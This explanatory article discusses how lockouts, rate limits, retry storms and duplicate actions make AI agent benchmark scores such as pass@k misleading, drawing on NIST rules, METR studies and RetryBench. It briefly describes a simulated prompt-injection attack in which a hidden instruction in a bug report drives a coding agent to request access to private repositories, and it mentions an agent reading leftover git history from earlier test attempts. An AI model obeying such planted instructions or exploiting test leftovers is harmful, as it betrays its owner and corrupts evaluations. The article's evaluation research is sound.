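# Failed attempts that change later odds: lockouts, rate limits and lost opportunities

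## Why test scores treat repeated attempts as independent

A failed attempt has a *lasting effect* when it changes the number of later attempts or their odds of success. Typing the wrong password too many times locks an account, and a chemist who spoils a batch has less material for the next one. Other failures waste only time. Someone who gets a crossword clue wrong can erase the answer and try again. People now give AI systems both kinds of task, but the standard scores for repeated attempts suit tasks like the crossword much better than tasks where failure has a lasting effect.

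### Agents, attempts and resets

An *AI agent* is a language model together with the software that lets it act, for instance by running commands, editing files or changing database records. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test agents, with a rule for deciding which results count as successes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the example of booking a flight. The agent may report that it booked the flight, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation at the end.

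An *attempt* is one complete try at a task, ending in success or failure. It can take hundreds of steps, and the agent may make and fix many small errors during it. A *reset* restores the environment to its starting state before the next attempt, so the reservation from the first attempt no longer exists and the files the agent deleted are back.

Testers have good reasons to start every attempt from a clean environment. Anthropic advises it because leftover files or exhausted memory can make several attempts fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Leftovers can also give an agent an unfair advantage, as happened in some internal tests when Claude read the git history (the log of changes to a code base) from earlier attempts. In separate experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Anthropic found that scores differed by 6 percentage points between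 the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. Comparing two agents therefore requires holding all these conditions constant. But a reset also removes any damage a failed attempt did, including damage that would have lasted in the real version of the task.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts per model per task. In one task, the agent has to credit a customer for returned payments and collect the processing fees. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in two of its eight attempts. In five others it charged the fees twice, which left the customer $344.20 short each time. Every attempt started from the same books, so these errors did not carry over to the next one. At a real bank, a second attempt after one of those failures would start with a wrong balance, two sets of charges to sort out, and possibly a call from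 the customer.

### pass@k and pass^k

Attempts are *independent* if their odds of success do not depend on how earlier attempts ended. Two common scores assume this independence. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. pass@k suits work where one good answer is enough, such as proposing several fixes for a bug, while pass^k suits customer service, where people expect the agent to get it right every time. Either can be the main result a paper reports. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares ways of training coding agents by their pass@3 on two benchmarks.

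To estimate pass@k for one task, researchers do not need to run many separate batches of k attempts. They run n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the successes c, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. If there are fewer than k failures, no such group exists and the estimate is 100%.

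The bank task above gives n = 8 and c = 2 for Opus 5.5. Of the 56 ways to pick three of the eight attempts, 20 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 20/56, or 64%. A more obvious method is to use the observed success rate of 25% and compute 1 − 0.75³, which gives 58%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the first method is preferable because it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true pass@k. The second method approximates that value only when n is large. For a whole benchmark, researchers compute the score for each task and then average the scores.

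Milletarì and Kundu also list the conditions the formula requires. The agent, the grading rule and the environment's set-up must stay fixed, and every attempt must end in success or failure. The agent must have a single true probability of success on each task, and its attempts must be independent, like tosses of one biased coin.

The pass@k calculation gives a group made up of attempts 1, 4 and 7 the same weight as one made up of attempts 1, 2 and 3, which is valid only if the order of the attempts carries no information. Suppose attempt 4 followed three failures in an environment that nobody had restored. Its result would then reflect those failures, so it could not be treated as a fresh try, and the number the calculation produced would no longer estimate pass@k.

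The estimator for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Rupawalla again says that this can be read as the probability that k fresh attempts all succeed only if the attempts are independent and identically distributed for a given task and configuration. Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely on the same data. On the 25 Bank-World tasks that involve no further instructions from a user, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 19 tasks and all eight times on none, so its pass@8 was 76% and its pass^8 was zero.

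Lasting effects of failure matter mostly for pass@k, which counts a success even after failed attempts and so depends heavily on the state in which a failure leaves the task. A series of k successes contains no failures, so a lockout after a wrong attempt cannot affect it, although successes may also use up resources.

### When the odds change from one attempt to the next

A more general formula drops the assumption of independence. Let h_i be the *conditional success rate*: the chance that attempt i succeeds, given that every earlier attempt failed. To fail k times in a row, an agent must fail the first attempt, then fail the second after having failed the first, and so on. Multiplying those chances gives the probability of total failure, and the rest is the probability of success:

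chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_k)

The formula holds however the attempts affect one another. If every h_i equals p, it reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k. If the third failure locks an account permanently, h_4 and all later rates are zero. The rates can also rise, as when the agent learns from an error message what went wrong and uses that on the next attempt.

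Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of succeeding on its first attempt at either of two versions of a task. In one version the chance stays at 20%, and in the other each failure halves it.

| Attempts made | Overall chance if h_i stays at 20% | h_i if each failure halves it | Overall chance if each failure halves h_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% | 28% |
| 3 | 49% | 5% | 32% |
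| 4 | 59% | 2.5% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.25% | 34% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.04% | 35% |

After five attempts the first agent has a 67% chance of having succeeded and the second has 34%, slightly less than two independent attempts would give. With a constant rate, further attempts bring the overall chance closer to 100%, but when the rate halves after each failure, the chance never exceeds about 35%. The halved rates (20%, 10%, 5% and so on) add up to only 40%, and the overall chance can't exceed their sum. It is a little lower than the sum because a later attempt matters only when all the earlier ones have failed. In general, if no single attempt is sure to succeed, unlimited attempts make success certain only if the rates add up to infinity.

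Halving is an invented figure, chosen for easy arithmetic. A test with resets provides little information about the right-hand column, because every attempt after a reset is a first attempt. Eight attempts with resets measure h_1 eight times and provide no information about h_2. The two agents in the table would get identical pass@5 scores on such a test, because the second agent would never have to try again after its own failure.

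Even without resets between attempts, a falling success rate would not by itself show that earlier failures did damage. The rate can also fall when a test mixes easy and hard tasks, because the tasks still unsolved after the first round are mostly the hard ones.

### METR's "unpunishing" tasks

Test designers are aware of the gap, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, has given the most detailed account of it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI agents about eight times on each task, and averaged the agents' results. They used the human times and the averages to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019,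 and their graph of the trend became one of the best known in the field.

In an appendix on limitations, Kwa and colleagues call the tasks "unpunishing" because very few of them punish a single mistake. This is partly because METR pays people to complete the tasks for comparison, and successful human runs would have been more expensive to collect on punishing tasks. They contrast the tasks with chess, where one blunder can greatly reduce the chance of winning. They add that few of the tasks require careful use of a scarce resource.

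They also tried to find out how much such differences matter. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the longer tasks for the presence or absence of 16 properties, which the paper calls "messiness" factors. Three of them bear directly on failures that leave something behind:

- "Resource limited": the task requires a one-time consumable resource that the agent cannot easily replenish, such as a limited number of queries to a checking program. Using that resource wisely must also matter more to the result than managing the ordinary limits on time, tokens and cost.
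- "Not easily resettable": the agent would find it difficult to return the parts of the environment that matter for success to their starting state, even if it had done nothing very obviously foolish, such as deleting everything. A task counts as easily resettable only if the agent can do this without having planned for it, though it may retrace its own steps.
- "Irreversible mistake availability": there is a greater than 20% chance that a fairly weak human worker would, in the first half of the time spent on the task, make a mistake that permanently lowers the best achievable score. The worker in question stands at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field and no prior knowledge of the task.

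All three definitions concern events within a single attempt. A task can have all three properties and still start afresh on the next run, so METR's data do not measure h_2, even with these labels. The labels do identify tasks in which an early error limits what the agent can still achieve, which is the same mechanism on a smaller scale.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each additional messiness property was associated with a drop of roughly 8.1% in the mean success rate. But scores improved similarly over time for messier and less messy tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

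The index adds up 16 properties, so an irreversible mistake counts for as much as the absence of fully automatic scoring or the presence of an unusual constraint. The 8.1% is an average over all 16 and does not isolate the effect of the three that matter here, which could account for most of the drop or almost none of it. The tasks also covered a narrow range of the index. Their mean score was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 by the paper's estimate.

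Kwa and colleagues also caution that they chose properties they expected to make tasks harder and to cause problems for the models of the time, so the list is "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". The measured link between messiness and failure may therefore be overstated, and it may fit much older or newer models less well. Their expectations were partly wrong in a small experiment in the same paper, where they scrambled the file names in a document-search task and made the prompt less specific. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, as expected, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The original prompt had led the model to search for a report under a slightly wrong name and then guess. Since a change this simple can have the opposite of the expected effect, the effect of irreversible mistakes needs to be measured separately.

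METR has revised its test several times since. Version 1.1, released in January 2026 (METR, 2026), raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, repaired or removed faulty tasks and moved the tests to different software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the current estimates, describes the method as the same, but with more tasks. In a note from the same month, one of the paper's main authors at METR still listed messiness among the ways the benchmarks differ from real work, and added that none of the tasks involved back-and-forth with a human.

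Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the admissions about unpunishing tasks and lax resource limits as part of its case that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace much of human knowledge work. That seems too strong a verdict on the trend, which held up in the messier half of the tasks. The complaint is harder to answer for failures that do lasting damage, because a set with very few punishing tasks cannot provide much evidence about them either way.

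METR has mostly been under pressure to find longer tasks. By February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the best models had nearly exhausted even the enlarged set. The next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and found models weaker where the work calls for judgment. For example, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These additions answer part of the criticism about realism, but longer and more open-ended tasks are not necessarily irreversible. An agent can spend a week on a badly specified project and still get a clean copy of it for the next attempt.

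## Accounts that lock after a fixed number of wrong tries

A *lockout* blocks all further login attempts after a set number of failures, either for a time or until someone restores access. Liu, Squires and colleagues explain in *Account Lockouts* that even the correct credentials don't work on a locked account, so a user who remembers the password one try too late still can't log in until the lockout ends.

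Lockout is probably the easiest lasting effect to write in terms of the conditional success rate h_i. If each entry of a password or code counts as one attempt, and the service generates a new random six-digit code every time, each guess has a one-in-a-million chance, however many came before it. If the code stays the same, each failure rules out one candidate, so the odds rise slightly, from one in 1,000,000 to one in 999,999 and so on. In both cases, the odds fall to zero once the account locks. With a limit of five wrong tries, h_6 is zero, but anyone who extrapolated from the first five results would expect it to be at least as high as h_1.

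### NIST's limit of 100

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules for logging in to government systems over a network. The current version, *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (July 2025), allows at most 100 consecutive failures with any one *authenticator*, meaning a password, code generator or other means of proving who the user is. After that, the service must disable the authenticator. To use it again, the user has to bind it to the account again, which normally means logging in some other way first.

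Temoshok and colleagues chose a maximum of 100 by weighing the likelihood of a correct guess against the need for account recovery when someone exceeds the limit. Their example is a six-digit code, which has a million possible values, so 100 different guesses at a fixed code have a one in 10,000 chance of success. If the code changes after each guess, the chance is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100, which is almost the same. A limit of 1,000 would raise the chance to one in 1,000, while a limit of five would cut it to one in 200,000 but require many more users to recover their accounts. Agencies may set a limit lower than 100.

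Only consecutive failures count towards the limit. After a successful login, the service should reset the count to zero, so a user who mistypes a password every few days never gets near the limit. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the web version of the rules, forbids services to reset the count when they send a new code to a user's phone.

A limit on wrong tries gives less protection to passwords that people choose themselves, because some are far more common than others. A guesser who starts with the most common ones has much better odds on the first few tries, and lower odds on later tries even before reaching the limit. NIST therefore requires services to reject common passwords, and advises them to block enough to cover the guesses an attacker would probably make before reaching the limit.

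Temoshok and colleagues set a stricter cap of ten consecutive failures for a PIN that unlocks a login key stored on the user's own device. The PIN must have at least four characters and should have six. Ten random guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a four-digit PIN and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit one. After the tenth consecutive failure, the user must use a different authenticator.

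A system that checks fingerprints or faces may allow five consecutive failures, or ten if it can detect fakes such as a photograph held up to the camera. It must then make the user wait at least 30 seconds before each further try. After 50 failures, or 100 if it can detect fakes, it must disable biometric login and offer another method if the user has already set one up.

A biometric check can reject the right person because sensor readings vary, and NIST wants this to happen in less than 5% of comparisons. If these errors were independent, a 5% rate would produce five rejections in a row about once in every 3.2 million series of five tries. A rightful user who fails five times therefore probably has a problem that will also make the sixth try fail, such as a cut on the finger. In that case, the odds were already low before the delay began, and the delay did not cause the later failures.

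### Permanent disabling, timed locks and growing delays

*Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, a NIST security control reproduced by CSF Tools, lets organisations choose among several responses to too many failed logins, including a lock for a set time, a lock until an administrator releases it, and a delay before the next login prompt. According to the control's notes, most automatic lockouts are temporary because a lock can deny service to legitimate users.

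The choice determines what the user loses after a failure. Permanent disabling reduces the chance of success to zero until the user or an administrator takes action. Under a timed lock, h_i is zero for a while and then returns to roughly its earlier value, so the user loses time but keeps the opportunity. If the lock lasts a day and the deadline is in an hour, there's no practical difference. With growing delays, early failures lose the user little time and later ones lose more. For example, *Blocked Accounts*, from UF Research Computing at the University of Florida, gives a limit of six failures, followed by blocks of one, five and then 15 minutes. Services can also combine these methods. Temoshok and colleagues suggest waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour as a user approaches the point at which the authenticator stops working.

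A timed lock may leave the user with fewer tries after it expires. Microsoft locks accounts in Entra ID, its cloud sign-in service, after ten failed sign-ins by default, or three for US government customers. The first lock lasts a minute. If the next sign-in after that also fails, the account locks again immediately, and the locks get longer if the failures continue. Microsoft doesn't disclose how quickly the locks lengthen, to make it harder for attackers to plan around them.

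Limits also vary widely. STIG Viewer's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) calls for a lock after three failures within 15 minutes, while NIST permits 100. An agent that stays within one policy's limit could therefore lock itself out under another without changing its behavior.

### When the rightful user is locked out

Low limits lock out many people who are only forgetful. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) reports that Brostoff and Sasse found a limit of three tries unfairly locked out 31% of users, while a limit of ten locked out 10%.

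If every user had the same chance of failing on each try, regardless of earlier results, and 31% failed three times in a row, then about 2% (0.31^(10/3)) would fail ten times in a row. The actual figure was five times as high. The likely explanation is a difficulty mix, in which some users had mistyped the password and soon got in, while others had forgotten it and gained little from seven more tries. Raising the limit helps the first group much more than the second.

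Anyone who knows a username can lock its owner out by entering wrong passwords until the account locks. The owner then cannot get in, even on a first attempt. MITRE's *Inducing Account Lockout*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, rates the likelihood of this attack as high. According to *CompChall* (2011), a paper on defences against password guessing, Yahoo reported that people bidding in its auctions had locked the accounts of rival bidders. Auctions end soon, so even a short lockout could make the victim lose the auction.

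Liu and colleagues estimated how many organisations this threatens. They first locked a test account, with permission, at an organisation of more than 5,000 employees, and its IT staff confirmed the result. They then looked for exposed login systems at the Fortune 1000 companies and at 1,066 higher-education organisations, and concluded that 58% of the companies and 77% of the educational organisations were vulnerable. These percentages don't measure how often anyone locks accounts this way.

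Raising the limit is not much of a defence. Microsoft points out that an automated attack can reach a threshold of 50 about as easily as one of five. A higher limit can still be worthwhile because it reduces accidental lockouts and helpdesk calls. More promising measures are meant to separate the owner's failures from everyone else's. Entra ID keeps separate counts for familiar and unfamiliar locations, so a stranger's wrong guesses are less likely to affect the owner. Temoshok and colleagues also permit services to screen out bots before login. Microsoft still warns that genuine users may sometimes be locked out.

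Lockout is therefore a little harder to include in a benchmark than it first appears. If each agent has a private copy of the account, no agent can lock out another or find that someone else has already used up the tries.

### What a reset hides

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to retrieve files from an old server. The account's owner has authorised the agent to log in and has given it a list of 20 passwords, but no longer remembers which one is correct. All 20 are equally likely, and the agent never tries the same password twice. After five wrong tries, the account locks until an administrator unlocks it.

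| Guess | Chance that this guess works, if all earlier ones failed | Overall chance of success so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/20 = 5.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1/19 = 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 1/18 = 5.6% | 15% |
| 4 | 1/17 = 5.9% | 20% |
| 5 | 1/16 = 6.3% | 25% |
| 6 and later | 0 | 25% |

The agent's chance is 25%, however persistent it is. Without the lock, it would be certain to succeed by the twentieth guess.

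In a benchmark version of this example, the task is to retrieve the files, so one attempt is a whole run of up to five guesses. The tester runs the agent four times, unlocking the account before each run, and the agent picks five passwords at random each time with no memory of previous runs. Each run has a 25% chance of success, so the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. This is the correct pass@4, but it is nearly three times the agent's chance at a company where nobody unlocks the account. There, h_1 is 25% and h_2, h_3 and h_4 are zero, so the right score to use is pass@1, which is also 25%.

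Small changes to the agent can change the benchmark score a lot without changing the real chance of success. If the agent could read its notes from earlier runs, four runs of five guesses would cover the whole list and success would be certain. If it always worked down the list from the top, all four runs would try the same five passwords, so they would succeed or fail together and the overall chance would be 25% again. Only the version that guesses at random, without memory of earlier runs, meets the independence condition behind pass@k, and that version gives the misleading 68%.

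The reset also changes which behaviour the test rewards. After four failures there are 16 passwords left, so the fifth guess has a 1/16 chance of working and otherwise locks the account. A careful agent might stop there and ask the owner for help, to keep the account usable, but the benchmark gives no credit for that. An agent that always stopped after four guesses would succeed in 20% of runs, compared with 25% for one that always made the fifth guess, and its pass@4 would be 59% rather than 68%. Anyone choosing by score would therefore pick the second agent, even though it locks the account in three out of four runs.

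### Software that keeps trying a password that has stopped working

The agent in the example tries a different password each time, but software often retries the same one. A wrong or expired password will normally fail again a second later, so repeating it doesn't improve the chance of success and may use up the allowed attempts. Entra ID remembers the last three wrong passwords in scrambled form and doesn't count repeats of them, whereas other systems count every failure. This feature doesn't work for organisations that check passwords on their own premises.

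*calls sudo three times when PAM forces password change*, a bug report from Red Hat, which makes a widely used version of Linux, describes an account that locked although its user had made no mistakes. In the title, sudo is the command that grants administrator rights, and PAM is the part of Linux that handles password checks. The user, whose password had expired, logged in to Cockpit, Red Hat's web page for managing servers, and chose a new password when prompted. Cockpit then tried to obtain administrator rights on the user's behalf, but the password check failed three times in about four seconds and the account locked. This happened every time the reporter repeated the steps on a system with a limit of three failed attempts. With a limit of four or five, the account did not lock and the new password worked.

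Red Hat's *cockpit bug fix and enhancement update* (2025) corrected the fault that July. Mukherjee (2022), in *Cockpit locking out users with strict password policies*, had already reported that moving from one server to another within Cockpit could also cause three failed tries and a lock. The user had not typed a wrong password in either case. With a limit of three, a program that makes three failed tries on its own locks the account. A tester who restored the account after every run could easily have recorded the fault as a brief login error.

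AI agents can run into the same trouble. *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, a guide for users of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), warns that coding agents usually treat a failed connection as a temporary fault and try again. Remote logins at the laboratory require a second confirmation from a person, so an agent working alone cannot succeed by retrying. The problem can also arise in the middle of a long job, when the agent's login ticket expires. The result looks like a failed login, and the agent begins to retry.

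The laboratory's system responds by blocking the machine's address for two minutes. Each further block lasts twice as long as the one before, so the tenth lasts 17 hours. The block applies to everyone who shares the address, so one agent can shut out a whole office. MIT CSAIL gives no figures on how often this happens, so its account is better evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is.

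It advises that the agent stop after a failed connection, tell the user and wait. It also asks users to shut down the agent before requesting help, because an agent that is still retrying will quickly trigger another, longer block.

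## Rate limits, overload and actions carried out twice

A *rate limit* caps the number of requests a service accepts in a given period. Unlike a lockout, which is triggered by failures, it applies to successful requests too, so an agent can use up its allowance without making any errors. The standard reply to a request over the limit is error code 429, "Too Many Requests". The agent then has to decide when to retry, and a poor choice can make the next request less likely to succeed, for that agent or for everyone else who uses the service.

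### Token buckets and backoff

Many services enforce a rate limit with a counter called a *token bucket*. Suppose the bucket holds at most ten tokens and starts full. Each accepted request removes one token, and one new token arrives every second until the bucket is full again. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request.

An agent that sends 15 requests at once therefore gets ten answers and five refusals. If it resends the five after one second, one goes through and four are refused again. If it waits five seconds instead, all five go through. The chance of success drops to zero and then recovers by itself, as with a very short timed lock. In this basic version, a refused request uses no token, so retrying too early wastes a call but doesn't prolong the wait.

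A server that refuses a request can include a "Retry-After" value, which gives the time to wait before trying again. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with an overloaded language-model server in which this value depended on the length of the queue and of the prompt. The client waited for the time given, or gave up if it was longer than two minutes. OpenAI's Python library has the same cut-off.

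When the service doesn't specify a waiting time, clients often use *exponential backoff*, waiting one second after the first failure, two after the second, four after the third and so on. Randomizing the delays keeps clients that failed at the same moment from all retrying at once. If a service rejects requests from 1,000 clients at the same moment and each waits exactly four seconds, all 1,000 retry together. If each picks a random delay between zero and eight seconds, the average wait is still four seconds, but only about 125 clients retry in any one second.

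### A penalty that fades

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a token bucket for an agent's permissions. The agent would start with very few and pay for any others out of a budget that refills over time. It would pay for every minute it holds a permission, and each request would raise the price of later ones, even if the system refused it. With the settings in their example, the price of a new permission is its normal price multiplied by

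1 + 0.25 × (sum of 2^(−age/30) over all earlier requests)

where age is the time since the earlier request, in minutes. A request made a moment ago adds 0.25 to the multiplier. After 30 minutes it adds half as much, and after an hour a quarter as much.

If the system refuses four requests that an agent makes in quick succession, a fifth request straight afterwards would cost twice the normal price (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2). After a wait of 30 minutes it would cost 1.5 times the normal price, and after an hour 1.25 times. Unlike a lockout, this penalty has no threshold at which the odds of success suddenly fall to zero. But if the budget can't cover the new total cost for ten minutes, the request goes to the agent's owner for approval.

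Parkinson and colleagues simulate an attack in which a malicious instruction, hidden in a public bug report, makes a coding agent request access to one private code repository after another. The first request already costs 1.16 times the normal price because the same owner's agent made two ordinary requests for a different task about 50 minutes earlier. The eighth costs 2.97 times the normal price, and the budget cannot cover a ninth.

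The simulation illustrates the rules with invented settings, and nobody has yet shown how real agents would respond to such penalties. An honest agent that repeats a request because of a brief fault would receive the same penalty as the attacker. The penalty also carries over between tasks, so a benchmark that restored the budget before each task would miss part of the penalty's effect.

### How retries keep a service down

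Retries can also add to the overload that made the first calls fail, and the extra load multiplies when programs call one another in layers. Suppose a travel app calls a booking service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database, and each caller tries up to three times. If the database is down, the payment service calls it three times for every request it receives. The booking service sends three requests for each one from the app, and the app tries three times, so one tap by a customer leads to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database calls.

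Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original fault has gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a service that can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives about 280. After a brief overload, replies take longer than the clients' timeout, so the clients send each request a second time and the service receives about 560 requests a second. It can't keep up, so replies stay late and the retries continue.

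Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, gave the name *metastable failure* to cases where a service stays overloaded after the trigger is gone because a feedback loop sustains the overload. They regard the loop as the root cause, since many triggers can lead to the same stuck state. Brooker (2021), in a blog post about their work, agrees about the root cause but finds most of the proposed cures more debatable. For example, changing a service's rules during an overload makes the service harder to reason about.

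Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports to find out how often this happens (*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, 2022). They searched more than 600 reports, according to Huang's conference slides (2022). They studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, and 21 of the failures came from public sources. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted over three days. In more than 55% of cases, engineers had to cut the load directly, for instance by dropping requests.

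These counts don't show what share of all faults become metastable failures, because companies tend to publish reports only on severe incidents. Some reports also left out details, so Huang and colleagues had to judge the cause themselves. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), employees of a large cloud company describe such failures as rare. This is compatible with the counts because retries usually help, and in the few cases where they don't, the outage can be long enough to make the news.

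Companies also accept some of this risk to save money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, which is ten times the load it can handle.

Retries can bring a problem back during an outage. On 29 May 2026, customers of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, began to get errors at 09:39 UTC. According to the preliminary account from Azure (2026), a system that distributes requests was using too much memory. Engineers disabled the faulty component at 12:17, and by 12:40 the service was recovering. At 14:40 they found that the problem had returned, this time because of a spike in retries from an internal service without a sufficient rate limit. They moved that traffic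 to a separate cluster, and the service was back to normal at 17:05. The account doesn't show whether the overload would have kept itself going, so it may not have been a metastable failure in the strict sense.

Zhang and Wang produced the full pattern in a controlled experiment. They measured how many calls per second a single graphics processor running an open language model could handle, and sent it artificial traffic at 60% of that rate. They then raised the traffic to 270% of capacity for 107 seconds and returned it to 60% for 12 minutes. The client abandoned any call that took longer than two minutes. In some runs, it then retried the call up to three times.

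Service recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge when the client didn't retry, but with retries, none of the calls it first sent during the 12 minutes after the surge got an answer. New calls arrived at 60% of capacity, but four tries each could bring the load to 240%. The client's random delays lasted at most three seconds, much too short to relieve a queue of two minutes or more.

The server was also still working on calls that the client had abandoned. Stopping that work did not restore service in any run, and only 12–38% of the later calls got an answer. Each retry went to the back of the queue and typically reached the processor less than half a second before it timed out. Limiting retries to 10% of first tries restored service, although many calls from the surge remained unanswered. Leaving the original work running and connecting each retry to it worked best. The client then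 received an answer to every call, though some arrived late.

In this experiment, the odds fell for every caller because they all shared the overloaded service. During the overload, a caller with no earlier failures was no more likely to succeed than one on a fourth try. As with lockouts, a benchmark that gives each agent a private copy of the service would miss this effect.

### Timeouts that hide a success

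A timeout means only that no answer arrived in time. If an agent books a hotel room and the call times out, the hotel may have the booking anyway, and a retry may book a second room. The agent can check for a booking first, but finding none doesn't settle the matter. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, distinguish three possibilities:

- The first call failed and will never take effect.
- It is still running and will take effect later.
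- It has taken effect, but the check returned out-of-date information.

A plain retry gives the right result in the first case and a duplicate in the other two, while doing nothing gives the right result in two of the three. RetryBench weights the cases equally when scoring, so these fractions don't measure how often each case occurs in practice. But they show that a second try can reduce the overall chance of success. The formula for success within k attempts assumes that the series stops at the first success. Here the agent can't see that it has succeeded, so it tries again and creates a duplicate.

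A caller can retry safely by attaching a unique label, called an *idempotency key*, to the request and reusing it for every retry. If the service recognises the key, it doesn't carry out the action again. This works only if the original request carried the key, the retry repeats that request exactly, and the service still has the key on record (it keeps keys for 24 hours in RetryBench's scenarios). When these conditions hold, a retry with the original key gives the right result in all three cases.

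RetryBench covers 1,728 decisions on four simulated software tasks, such as publishing a release or posting a review comment. In the first of its two studies, the prompt included the rules for keys and the valid key. Most versions of the prompt also included a second key that would give no protection. In the main comparison, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reused the valid key every time. A third, GPT-5.6 Luna, chose differently depending on how the prompt described the second key.

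| Description of the second key | Luna reused the valid key | Luna used the invalid key | Luna did not retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key shown | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

Other wordings gave a similar result. Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt called the other key some kind of "recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when the description was neutral. With the "unrelated" label, Luna left the task unresolved in 18 cases, although a safe retry was available. A tester who counted only duplicates would miss this, because the last two rows of the table look equally good by that count.

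The second study included no key and didn't state how reliable the check was. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. Liu and colleagues don't claim that either rate is better, but the order of the options shouldn't affect whether a model risks a duplicate.

All of these models answered with reasoning mode off and made only one decision per task, which limits what a perfect score means. Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Li in which agents worked through many steps. When the original call took effect late, Sol produced duplicates in 65% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 25%. The duplicates came from agents that had left out the original key or changed it. None of the 432 repeat requests that reused the key in such cases produced a duplicate.

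Some services don't support keys, but an agent can still check whether an action took effect before trying it again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this as its main idea. The study gave Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, two office tasks in a simulator that produced timeouts, delayed updates and partly completed actions. One task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The main comparison used 300 runs, half of them with software that checked the outcome before allowing a retry and also attached idempotency keys.

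At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. Runs with duplicates could still count as successes, probably because the formal test checked the customer's status and activation date but not the number of messages.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit for a sensible agent, because in the other half of the runs the model was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. A separate test on the customer task gives better evidence about retries themselves. Agents succeeded about 58% of the time when they retried blindly, about 72% when they checked first and retried only if necessary, and about 80% when they checked and never retried. The difference between the last two figures may be chance, but the retries brought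 no visible gain. A retry can repair a real failure, but it can also time out or create a duplicate.

### Passing and permanent faults

Backoff and keys make a retry less harmful, but neither helps if the fault is permanent, and the first error often looks the same whether the fault is temporary or permanent. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents tell the difference by deliberately breaking the environment in coding tasks that agents could normally attempt. In one version, the sandbox (the isolated computer where the agent's commands run) rejected two calls and then worked again. In another, it stayed down. Both versions began with the same connection error, so they counted the evidence of a permanent loss as sufficient only after three failures in a row.

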